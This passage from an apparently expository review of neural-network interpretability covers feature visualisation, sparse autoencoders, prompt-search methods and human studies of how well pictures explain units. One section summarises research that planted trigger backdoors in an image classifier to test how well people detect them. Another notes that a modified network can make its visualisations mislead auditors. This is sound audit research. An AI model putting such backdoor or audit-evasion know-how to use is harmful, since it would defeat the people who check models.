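w × max(0, 1 − α|c|)

where c is the feature's contribution to the activation that w multiplies, and α sets the strength of the edit. Suppressing the main "church" feature cut accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on other classes. In a photograph containing both a church and a golf ball, it changed the network's answer from "church" to "golf ball".

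These edits are good evidence that the network uses the features, which a picture alone cannot show, but weaker evidence about what the features mean. Flovik had selected the church feature because it was active for churches, so removing it was likely to affect that class. The tower feature is more informative, because suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, even though both classes activated it. Flovik suggests that the network can also recognise churches by other features, such as steeples and stained glass.

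### Structures inside neurons

*Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* applies the same approach to microscopy. Jisung Park and colleagues trained a convolutional network on more than 100,000 images of neurons to distinguish healthy cells from cells with three kinds of mutation linked to Parkinson's disease. Dyes marked the nuclei, the mitochondria (which supply energy) and the lysosomes (which break down waste). Some of the network's channels responded to both mitochondria and lysosomes.

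A sparse autoencoder separated many of these responses. The optimised pictures showed mitochondria, the envelope around the nucleus, and mitochondria and lysosomes clustered near it. The autoencoder used a gate that switches each feature fully on or off, which gives no useful gradient, so Park and colleagues replaced it with a smooth function during optimisation. The pictures were therefore optimised for slightly altered versions of the features.

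They checked the pictures by eye, placing them beside real cells with maps of where each feature was active. Each dye had its own colour channel, so they could identify the structure in a picture more easily than in an ordinary photograph. But they made pictures with 16 combinations of settings and three random starts for each combination, which leaves some room for choosing the clearest.

Activation maps can mislead too. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, point out that attention in a vision transformer mixes information from the whole image, so the patch where a feature is active may not be what activates it. One feature that seemed to detect an open mouth also needed eyes and a nose, as in a roaring face. Inserting the patches selected by their causal method into images restored the feature's activation better than inserting those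 where it had been most active. Park and colleagues chose a convolutional network partly to reduce this problem, because each of its activations depends on a more limited area of the image.

### Why text is harder

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers called an embedding. Gradient ascent works by making small changes, which are possible for pixels but not for tokens. It can adjust the embeddings instead, but the result usually corresponds to no real token, and the nearest real one may produce a much lower activation. According to *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024), attempts in 2018 to solve this problem by treating the choice of token as continuous had moderate success on smaller models but failed on BERT, a language model from Google.

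Researchers therefore mostly searched collections of text for the passages that activate a unit most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that searching only one dataset can give a clear but wrong idea of what a unit does. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated unit 221 in BERT's final layer asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they were about people taking out things such as a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

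Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether this was common by judging sets of ten sentences without knowing how they had been selected. Two annotators both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets that most activated a single unit (80%), and in 27 of the 33 sets that most activated a random direction (82%). They agreed on a pattern in only 4 of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences (14%). On average, each unit had 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

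They explain this partly by the geometry of BERT's activations. Similar sentences get similar activations and therefore form clusters. The sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from the same cluster, so they have something in common even if the direction has no general meaning. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the activation space, with its own clusters at the edge.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) instead uses one very diverse dataset and studies units that promote a particular next word, which should behave more consistently. It notes that the illusion could still occur if a unit reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

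### Searching for a prompt

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method researchers first developed for attacking language models, can optimise text directly. It uses the gradient to estimate how the activation would change if any token in the prompt were replaced with any other. It then tries some of the most promising replacements and keeps the best.

The trial is necessary because the estimate can be far off. In a simplified case, a single number z represents each token and the activation is 2z − z². The current token has z = 0, where the gradient is 2. For replacements with z = 1 and z = 3, the estimated gains are therefore 2 and 6, but the actual changes are +1 and −3.

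Prompts found this way are usually gibberish, so Thompson and colleagues subtract a penalty for text to which a language model assigns low probability. Their program evolves eight prompts at once, each with a different penalty strength, so a user can choose between readable prompts and ones that produce higher activations.

They applied it to units in Pythia-12B, an open language model. One unit responded strongly to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". Combinations such as "i.e. for example", which would be hard to find in ordinary text, activated it even more. Above an activation of 5, almost every prompt contained something related to examples. Below 5, many unrelated prompts also activated it, so the unit was mixed. Maximising the activation would not have revealed this, because it finds only prompts at the top of the range. The search was also unreliable,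 as the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs.

Cardoso and colleagues searched for prompts that strongly activate 486 sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They found that the tokens ranked highest by the gradient were hardly more likely to improve a prompt than those further down the shortlist, though they accounted for most of the largest improvements. Their method, ADAPT, first builds several groups of prompts from words to which the model assigns a high probability. It then alternates between using the gradient and using the model to choose replacements. ADAPT reached a higher activation than Greedy Coordinate Gradient for 70% of the features and beat Thompson and colleagues' method for 79%.

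ADAPT can also target two features together. For one feature related to Marvel films and another related to magnets, it produced a prompt containing "Stark magnet", a reference to the character Tony Stark. In a separate test, penalising improbable text lowered the activations that Greedy Coordinate Gradient reached without making its prompts noticeably easier for three raters to interpret.

### Training a model to write the examples

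All these methods need a new search for each feature. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, instead trained a language model to write suitable text for any direction. They started with a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, the model they wanted to study, and inserted the direction into its activations. The copy first learned from directions paired with matching text. It then learned by trial and error, with the reward

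s = max cos(v, h_t)

where v is the direction and h_t is the original model's activations at token t of the generated text. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, and the maximum is over all the tokens scored. Anyone can check a generated text by running it through the original model.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested this on 512 sparse-autoencoder features that they had not used in training. The best of eight generated texts activated the feature in 89% of cases. For about 30% of the features, it activated the feature more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 million tokens. The method also worked on directions built from labelled texts about 334 known concepts. Another language model picked the right concept from ten options 96% of the time when shown eight generated texts, compared with 61% when shown passages from the collection.

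Of the features, 6.5% stayed inactive for all 64 texts the model wrote. Rare features and features that depend on position were harder to activate. The method failed on 29% of features related to lists and tables, but on only 0.1% of those related to topics. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that a direction alone may not contain enough information about the context in which such a feature becomes active.

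Strong examples also gave too narrow a view, as the single picture of the dog's head did. When a language model described features from the generated texts, its descriptions identified only 38% of the real passages that activated those features. Descriptions based on real passages identified 71%. The generated texts were less varied because the reward depends only on how well each text matches the direction. Choosing the most varied texts instead of the strongest did not close the gap.

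## Tests of whether the pictures explain what a unit does

Someone who understands what a unit responds to should be able to predict its activation for an input they have not seen. De Schamphelaere and colleagues applied this idea to descriptions written by a language model, and other researchers have applied it to pictures, using human volunteers. A volunteer may predict wrongly because they could not make sense of the picture, or because they understood it and it misled them. Prediction scores cannot separate these causes, so researchers have also compared the pictures with the network's behaviour without using human viewers.

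### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to test how well people can predict the activations of units inside a convolutional network. In each trial of the main task, a participant saw nine reference images that activated a channel of GoogLeNet strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The references were photographs in some trials and optimised pictures, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, in others. The participant then chose which of two new photographs, one from each extreme of the channel's activations, activated it strongly. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

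Ten people took part in the first experiment. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with optimised pictures and 92% with photographs, and did little better than guessing without references. With photographs they also answered about 3.7 seconds faster and felt more confident. A second experiment with 23 people produced a larger gap, 72% against 91%. Publications often show only one picture per unit, but when participants saw a single strongly activating image, scores fell to 64% with an optimised picture and 73% with a photograph.

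Participants scored only slightly better on channels that Olah and colleagues had selected as particularly interpretable than on random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. People with experience of convolutional networks did no better than lay people, although with 23 participants a small advantage could have gone unnoticed.

Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the test easy so they could estimate the best that people could do. The test also favoured photographs in one respect. If a bird detector's top photographs all show birds on branches, someone who thinks it detects branches will still pick the right photograph, since the new one probably contains a branch too.

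### Covering part of a photograph

Optimised pictures are supposed to avoid this problem. To test this, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task in which participants would make errors if they mistook the branch for the bird. They took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet unit and made two copies, each partly covered by a uniformly coloured square of 90 by 90 pixels. They placed the square where it left the activation lowest in one copy and highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

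The study split 323 crowd workers into groups that saw different kinds of reference image or none. Optimised pictures helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Workers who saw optimised pictures answered correctly 67% of the time, against 60% for those who saw no references. The groups that saw photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch all scored 66% or 67%.

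Even the seven-point gain over no references is less impressive than it looks. A participant who knew nothing about the unit could have scored about 63% by always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered, or by always choosing the copy whose square hid a more uniform area, such as blue sky. Inattention probably doesn't explain the low scores, because two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the crowd workers.

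Accuracy varied widely between units. People did well on one unit that apparently responded to yellow and black, but were close to chance or just above it on most. Zimmermann and colleagues also point out that a square of fixed size may not fit the part of the photograph that matters, which limits how well anyone can do. This makes real differences between the kinds of reference image harder to detect. The results show that optimised pictures have no large advantage, but they could have a small one.

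### Nine networks and harder trials

Both studies used GoogLeNet, the network on which researchers had done most of the tuning of the pictures. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task of choosing between two photographs for 767 units from nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed their quality checks.

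With natural exemplars as references, people scored around 80% on every network. Optimised pictures helped less on every network where they were used. The researchers didn't use them for the two vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted way to make them. Newer networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and some were harder.

The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%. Scores with exemplars did not depend on accuracy, but scores with optimised pictures tended to fall as accuracy rose. More accurate networks may have units that are harder to depict, or the method may suit GoogLeNet better than newer networks. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of optimisation steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network, but could not revisit every choice that earlier researchers had made with GoogLeNet in mind. The decline is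 therefore only weak evidence that higher accuracy makes units harder to depict.

An adversarially robust network has learned to resist the small changes that turn a photograph into an adversarial example. Optimised pictures from a robust ResNet-50 helped people significantly more than those from an ordinary ResNet-50, and more than those from any other network except GoogLeNet. A plausible reason is that fewer noise patterns excite a robust network, so the optimisation is less likely to end up with one. But exemplars still helped much more, and robust training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs.

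The most worrying result is that people did much worse when the task was made harder. The original task asked them to choose between the two most extreme photographs in the dataset. For two networks, the researchers instead used strongly activating photographs from around the 99th percentile, which still activated the unit more than about 99% of the rest, and correspondingly less extreme weak ones. With optimised pictures, people scored close to chance. Their scores with exemplars also dropped sharply, and dropped further when the photographs came from the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy in the original task were not necessarily easy in the harder one.

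A mixed unit might cause such a drop if its strongest activations come from one kind of image and its moderate ones from another. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for signs of this in the distribution of activations and found a single peak with a smooth tail. This does not rule out mixed units, since responses to different kinds of image can overlap in strength. Whatever the cause, someone who has studied only extreme images does not seem to know how a unit behaves on slightly less extreme ones.

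### Guessing by elimination

Even the good scores may overstate how much people understood. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the two-choice task with photographs as references, but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the activation ranking. These contained almost no information about what the unit responds to, so people should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% on a ResNet-50 and 53.6% on the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

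The likely explanation is that participants could still see the weakly activating photographs. If several of them show corn, and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, a participant can choose the other without knowing what the unit detects. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the order of two networks in the 2023 study. People had scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32, but the subtraction leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32.

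However, elimination does not explain why exemplars did better than optimised pictures. When Borowski and colleagues ran trials without weakly activating references, scores were lower, but exemplars still did better.

Colin and colleagues then replaced the two-choice task with two others that participants could not solve by elimination. They used features from sparse autoencoders rather than single units, and compared six vision transformers. Two were ordinary classifiers trained on labelled photographs. The other four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) were foundation models, which developers train on large collections of images so that others can adapt them to many tasks. For each feature, participants saw a picture made with MACO, nine photographs that activated the feature strongly, and heat maps showing which regions of those photographs mattered. Participants then either clicked on the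 place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active, or described the feature in their own words.

The score for a click depends on the heat map of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels whose values do not exceed that of the clicked pixel, and m the same share for the map's average value. The score is

s = 0.5p / m, if p is below m

s = 0.5 + 0.5(p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

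Suppose the average value lies at m = 0.7, because a few very active pixels pull it up. A click at p = 0.85 scores 0.75, and a click at p = 0.35 scores 0.25. Hitting a pixel of average value always scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. But random clicking would average 0.4 in this example, because 70% of clicks would score 0.25 on average and the other 30% would score 0.75. The scores are therefore not perfectly comparable between features whose heat maps have different shapes.

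The analysis included 377 participants. The median click score was 86 out of 100 for the larger of the two ordinary classifiers, about 80 for CLIP and DINOv3, and 71 for SigLIP and DINOv2. The ranking based on descriptions was similar. All four foundation models were less understandable than the classifier of the same size, both in how well descriptions matched the photographs and in how closely different people's descriptions agreed.

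People could not reliably tell when they had understood a feature. They were most confident about DINOv2, averaging 3.68 on a five-point scale, although it had the lowest click score and the least agreement between descriptions. This is the gap Jacovi and Goldberg describe between an explanation that convinces people and one that is true of the model.

Colin and colleagues conclude that the difference between networks "is not a capability tradeoff", because none of their measures of understanding correlated significantly with performance on three visual tasks. The evidence for this is thin. The rank correlations with ImageNet accuracy were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.60, and a sample of only six networks could easily miss a real relationship of that strength. They did find a strong correlation, 0.91, between click scores and how narrowly a network's features were active within an image.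 The 2023 study found no similar pattern among individual units. The two results are compatible because only the first compares whole networks, but the pattern needs testing on more of them.

The study also does not show how much the optimised pictures contributed. Everyone saw these pictures together with photographs and heat maps, and might have scored just as well without the optimised ones.

### Whether newer pictures do better

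Most of these experiments tested the method from 2017. Fel and colleagues repeated the task with covered squares to compare that method with MACO, using class units from two convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Among 174 participants, those who saw MACO pictures did significantly better than those who saw the older ones. Participants who saw the older pictures did not do significantly better than those who saw none. MACO's transparency mask, which hides unimportant areas, made no significant difference. The vision transformer was the hardest of the three networks to understand.

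Class units are an easy case in one respect, since everyone knows what they are supposed to detect. Fel and colleagues also did not include photographs as an alternative, so their study shows that MACO improved on the older method but not that it matched exemplars. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis that reports the same experiment, adds that testing one unit at a time may not be advisable because of superposition, and suggests repeating the test with meaningful directions. If units mix several features, a low score may mean that the researchers chose the wrong thing to picture. Colin and colleagues ran a partial version of such a test using sparse autoencoders, but they had no comparison group without the pictures.

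Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with other methods in a study of 58 people. It had three parts:

- rating how well a picture reflected a given class name
- rating how well a picture of an inner unit matched photographs that activate the unit
- describing a picture without any hints

VITAL did best in all three parts. In the last part, a language model measured how similar each description was to the correct class name, on a scale where 1 means identical. VITAL's median score was more than 0.2 higher than the other methods' medians.

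The free descriptions are the best evidence here that VITAL's pictures are clear, because participants had no label to influence them. The ratings for inner units are less informative, because VITAL uses strongly activating patches of photographs to make its pictures, so some resemblance to such photographs is to be expected. An irrelevant background that appears in both would also make the match look better.

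A second study, with 42 people, tested prediction. For nine inner units of a ResNet-50, participants were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the 2017 method. These scores are far higher than the 67% that Zimmermann and colleagues found for the 2017 method in GoogLeNet, even though Görgün and colleagues say they followed an established version of the same protocol. Their nine units or their images may have been easier. They report no results for photographs or for participants who saw no pictures, so we don't know whether VITAL's images help people more than the photographs it learns from.

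### Finding planted faults

Exemplars can only show things that are in the dataset, so a fault triggered by something outside it might be easier to find with optimised pictures. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested this by planting 12 faults in a ResNet-50, so that they knew the right answers. They changed some training images and labels, then trained the network further. A smiley-face sticker then caused the network to label images "bullfrog" in 96% of cases. Giving any image the texture of elephant skin produced the label "ice cream", and a fork in a photograph produced "cicada" 31% of the time.

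The researchers then used nine methods to create images that push the network towards the wrong answer. Four of these were versions of feature visualisation, and most of the rest came from research on tricking networks. For each fault, people had to identify the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A thousand people took part, 100 for each method and 100 for all methods combined.

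Feature visualisations of the class unit were among the least useful when made with Fourier coordinates, the usual choice since 2017, but among the most useful when a small network generated the images. The network under study and the target were the same, so the difference must come from how the images were made. It is therefore risky to conclude from one unhelpful picture that a network contains nothing hidden.

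Pictures of inner units did not help much. For each fault, Casper and colleagues chose the ten units in the second-to-last layer that most increased the score of the wrong class. They think these pictures failed because networks usually recognise a trigger through many units together, and the individual units also respond to many other things. Testing one unit at a time would not reveal this problem, because people can know what each of ten units responds to and still not know what the network will do.

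No single method led people to the right trigger more than half the time, and none worked for faults triggered by the style of the whole image. Combining all nine methods gave the highest score, but not by a statistically significant margin. Casper and colleagues note that 12 faults and a multiple-choice survey are a limited basis for rejecting a method. But they also think real faults may be harder to find, because planted ones create unusually strong links between trigger and answer. People looking for real faults also don't have a list of eight options to choose from.

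### Comparing the route through the network

All the tests with people measure how useful the pictures are. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, instead asked whether a network processes an optimised picture the way it processes photographs. Two photographs of aeroplanes should activate many of the same units, such as units for wings, before the network classifies them as aeroplanes. If an optimised picture of the aeroplane class explains how the network recognises aeroplanes, it should activate those units too.

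Their check uses the class units of GoogLeNet, because the correct meaning of a class unit is known. For each earlier layer, they computed three similarities between sets of activations:

- same: two photographs of one class
- different: photographs of two different classes
- picture: a photograph and an optimised picture of the same class

They measured similarity by rank correlation, which is high when two images put the units of a layer in nearly the same order, from least to most active. They then rescaled the result:

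r = (picture − different) / (same − different)

An r of 1 means that the optimised picture is as similar to photographs of its class as they are to each other, and an r of 0 means that it is only as similar to them as photographs of something else are. For example, if the similarity to photographs of the class is 0.50 for other photographs of that class, 0.30 for photographs of something else and 0.32 for the optimised picture, r is 0.1.

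In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, r was close to 0. In many of these layers, photographs of cats had no more in common with optimised pictures of cats than with photographs of flowers or pizzas. Similarity rose only in the last third, where we should expect some rise because the optimisation makes the picture activate the same class unit at the end of the network. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

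Differences in the earliest layers are not a serious problem, since a picture could have strange colours and still show the right object. They are more serious in layers that seem to detect complex patterns and parts of objects. Even a perfect picture of a class unit might not score 1, because photographs of a class also share things the class unit does not depend on, such as sky behind aeroplanes. This could explain a value well below 1, but is unlikely to explain one near 0.

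Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. Their experiment supports this for class pictures made with the 2017 method in GoogLeNet, but it does not show whether the same is true of MACO or VITAL. VITAL would probably do better on their check, because it makes the picture's activations resemble those of real images in several layers. However, a method can be designed to pass the check and still include irrelevant content, such as the sky, so Geirhos and colleagues describe the check as necessary but not sufficient.

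### What a maximum cannot reveal

Better optimisation might bring the picture closer to the input that truly activates the unit most. However, even the exact maximum says little about the unit's other responses. Consider two possible units with a single input x between 0 and 1:

f(x) = x and g(x) = x²⁰

Both f and g have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1. Feature visualisation would therefore give identical results for them, even if it also showed the input with the lowest activation and the activations at both extremes. But at x = 0.8, f is 0.8 and g is about 0.01. Someone predicting the activation there from the visualisation alone must give the same answer for both units, and that answer will be wrong by at least 0.39 for one of them. They also cannot tell whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

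Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider functions whose inputs are lists of numbers between 0 and 1, and assume that an observer knows the exact inputs with the highest and lowest activations, as well as those two activations. Always guessing the midpoint is then never wrong by more than half the range:

error ≤ (maximum − minimum) / 2

According to the theorem, no way of interpreting the visualisation can guarantee errors below half the range. For every unit and every prediction rule, there is another unit with the same visualisation for which the rule's largest error is at least that large.

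Knowing more about the unit often doesn't help. The result still holds if the observer knows that the function is a neural network, that it was trained to minimise its errors on data, or that it never decreases as its inputs rise. The functions f and g both meet this last condition. Even a weighted sum can't be recovered once there are two inputs. The sums 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both have their minimum at (0, 0) and their maximum at (1, 1), but at (1, 0) they give 0.9 and 0.1. Prediction is guaranteed to work only in very simple cases, such as a straight line with one input. If the observer knows that the activation can change only slowly, they can at least tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

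How much a visualisation reveals about a unit depends on which inputs are permitted. For the earlier unit 3x₁ − 4x₂, multiplying the best input of length 1 by its activation gives back the weights, so the visualisation reveals everything about the unit. This works only because the unit is a weighted sum with no constant term. For units deep inside a network, fixing the input's length does not guarantee that the visualisation will reveal everything.

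### Suggesting an idea and testing it

The theorem describes the worst case. It proves that another unit with the same visualisation could exist, but not that trained networks contain many such pairs. It also assumes that the observer has no other information, whereas in practice people compare several pictures, look at photographs and know something about the objects in them. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiments predicted activations better than chance. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns guarantees rather than average performance.

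But the results on harder trials suggest that the problem also arises in practice. Optimised pictures helped with choosing between the most extreme photographs, which requires knowledge of the two ends of a unit's range. They were almost useless once the photographs were slightly less extreme. Similarly, the functions f and g agree at both ends but disagree in between.

Geirhos and colleagues say feature visualisation is still useful for studying what is inside a network. They recommend it for exploratory work, which looks for possible explanations, but not for confirmatory work, which tests whether an explanation is true. They also recommend combining it with other methods, including natural exemplars. They advise against relying on the pictures when auditing a network that somebody else trained, because someone who can modify a network can make its optimised pictures misleading while hardly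 changing its outputs for ordinary images.

This division of labour fits some of the better work with pictures. Olah and colleagues used further pictures and photographs to correct their first impression of GoogLeNet's unit 143, and Flovik tested his features by suppressing them. Pictures can be valuable in such projects even if they often suggest wrong ideas, as long as those ideas take little effort to test.

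Exemplars also need checking, because Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the top examples from a single dataset can suggest a clear but wrong meaning. Zhou and colleagues identify a problem with collecting every photograph whose activation exceeds some threshold. Strong activations are rare, so most of the selected photographs are likely to lie just above the threshold. A small change to the threshold can therefore change much of the selection, and the unit may then appear to mean something different. This is less of a concern for the nine most extreme photographs used in most of the experiments with people, but those show only the top of the unit's range.

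Pictures are easiest to judge when the right answer is known independently. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the technique to a network that predicts human brain activity. One of the network's outputs represents the fusiform face area, a region known to respond strongly to faces. Optimising an image for that output produced face-like pictures from several starting points, which is good evidence that the technique can identify what an output really responds to. However, the picture with the highest activation was not the most face-like, and the paper recommends choosing representative pictures by eye. That is reasonable for illustrating a known result, but when the function of a region or unit is unknown, choosing the most recognisable picture would favour whatever the researcher expected to see.

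## What readable pictures cost in accuracy and computation

Feature visualisation changes the input, and a sparse autoencoder trains on recorded activations. Neither changes the network's weights, so its answers stay the same. In *SALVE*, ResNet-18's accuracy changed only when Flovik intervened in its weights or activations. Weakening the "tower" feature by editing the weights had the side effect of slightly raising accuracy on chain saws, apparently because the network had learned to treat tower shapes as evidence against a chain saw.

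Visualising a trained network does not reduce its accuracy, but the pictures are often hard to use. Some researchers have therefore tried building networks whose units are easier to read, which can reduce accuracy, require more computation, or both.

### Robust training

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on each training image. Robust training first looks for the small change δ that increases the error most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image:

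minimise the average of [ max error(x + δ) ], with δ no longer than ε

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 this way in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, with ε set to 3 and pixel values between 0 and 1. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this allows every value to change by about 0.008, which people would hardly notice. Searching for the worst change took seven gradient steps per image, so training needed roughly eight times the usual computation.

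They then maximised units in the last layer before the class scores, using 200 steps of gradient ascent and no regulariser. This gave meaningless patterns on an ordinary ResNet-50 but recognisable features on the robust one, where a unit produced the same feature from different starting images. The test photographs that activated the unit most also contained that feature. Because there was no regulariser, none of the picture could have come from one. People also predict activations better from pictures generated from a robust ResNet-50 than from an ordinary one, though photographs still help them more.

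The robust networks were less accurate on ordinary photographs:

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | Robust ResNet-50 | 57.90% | 35.16% |
| Restricted ImageNet (9 broad classes) | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 98.01% | 4.74% |
| Restricted ImageNet (9 broad classes) | Robust ResNet-50 | 92.39% | 81.91% |

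Even on the easier dataset, the error rate rose from 2.0% to 7.6%. These figures are from 2019, and later training methods may reduce accuracy less.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) explain the loss with an invented task. The right answer, y, is +1 or −1. One strong clue equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Many faint clues each vary randomly around a small value with the same sign as y.

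Suppose there are 10,000 faint clues, each with an average of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1. Each clue alone is right only about 51% of the time, but their average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every clue by 0.06 moves that average to the wrong side, so a classifier that relies on it is right only 0.1% of the time. The same shift can't turn the strong clue from +1 to −1, so a classifier that uses only that clue stays at 95%. Robust training therefore gives up nearly five points of accuracy in return for protection. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in their task, any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs has at most 19% under attack.

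The example also suggests that the pictures improve because a network that has learned to ignore very small changes to an image, as people do, is more likely to rely on things people can see. However, the clearer pictures describe only the robust network. An ordinary network may still get some of its accuracy from faint patterns that mean nothing to people.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic", because very similar images with different labels are so rare that they don't appear in the benchmark test sets. If so, a classifier that is both accurate and robust should be possible, and the trade-off would come from current training methods. This is compatible with the theorem, which concerns a task designed so that the only robust clue is sometimes wrong.

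The loss of accuracy also depends on how strong an attack the network is trained to resist. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Tsipras and colleagues' ordinary network reached 92.20% accuracy. Training against the weakest attack they tried lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, while training against the strongest lowered it by more than 16. Mild robust training might therefore improve the pictures with little loss of accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues' results don't show whether it does, because they used the same fairly strong attack for both datasets.

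### Rewarding units that respond to one class

It seems natural to want units that each respond to one kind of thing. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested what happens when training encourages or discourages this. They measured how strongly a unit favours one class with the index

SI = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and m₂ its average for all the others. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has an index of 0.5. They then trained networks to minimise

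error − α × (average SI)

A positive α rewards selective units and a negative α penalises them.

A ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, reached 51.57% accuracy without a term rewarding or penalising selectivity. Its average selectivity index was 0.35, which means that a unit responds about twice as strongly to the class that activates it most as to the other classes. Penalising selectivity with α = −1 lowered the index to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.60%. With α = −3 the index fell to 0.12, and accuracy was about the same as in the ordinary network. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest strength tested, and at α = 5 accuracy was about 25%.

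Adding any goal to training can lower accuracy, so some loss at high strengths is unsurprising. But penalties lowered accuracy much less than rewards of the same strength. At a strength of 2, the networks trained with the penalty were about six points more accurate than those trained with the reward.

The penalised networks might have kept their selectivity in combinations of units, where the index would not measure it. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the most selective weighted sums of activations. These also became less selective, so the networks had not simply moved the same information into combinations of units.

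The other two networks did not become more accurate under the penalty, but they could lose most of their selectivity and stay nearly as accurate. One of them, trained on CIFAR-10, lost about two points of accuracy when its average selectivity index fell to a twentieth of its original value.

These results count against explaining a classifier by finding one unit per class, but they are weaker evidence about readable units in general. GoogLeNet's fur-texture unit would respond to many animals and so score low on this index, yet people can say what it detects. Leavitt and Morcos did not ask people to interpret any units, so we don't know whether the more accurate networks were harder to understand.

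### Pushing features onto single units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to reduce the number of mixed units in language models by replacing the function that produces the activations. Theirs, called SoLU, multiplies each value in a layer by its share of the layer's softmax:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

SoLU favours features that belong to one unit. For example, the activations (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, 4. SoLU barely changes the first, to roughly (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but shrinks the second to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter of its former length. This pushes training towards giving each important feature its own unit.

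The units became easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. One would expect this if superposition helps a model perform well.

Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a step called LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. People who did not know which model a unit came from could quickly find a clear explanation for 60% of units, up from 35%. The gain was smaller in the largest models.

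However, the repair may have undone part of the improvement. If SoLU makes a whole pattern of activations smaller, LayerNorm can enlarge it again. Mathematically, the softmax divides every value in the layer by the same total, and LayerNorm cancels that division:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x × exp(x))

Elhage and colleagues interpreted the activations before LayerNorm, where a feature spread over many units looks faint. LayerNorm may strengthen the feature before later layers receive it. The researchers found some evidence that this happens, and suspect that SoLU makes some features clearer by making others even harder to find. They still consider SoLU an improvement because people can understand more units than before.

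Clearly explaining 60% of the units therefore does not amount to explaining 60% of what the model does. With LayerNorm, the models perform as well as ordinary ones and more of their units are readable, but someone who studies only the readable units may understand less of the model than they think.

### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while restricting the connections between units. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each layer to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained.

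The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a piece of text in the code should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, which they call a circuit, that could still do the task when everything else was frozen at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted code equally well.

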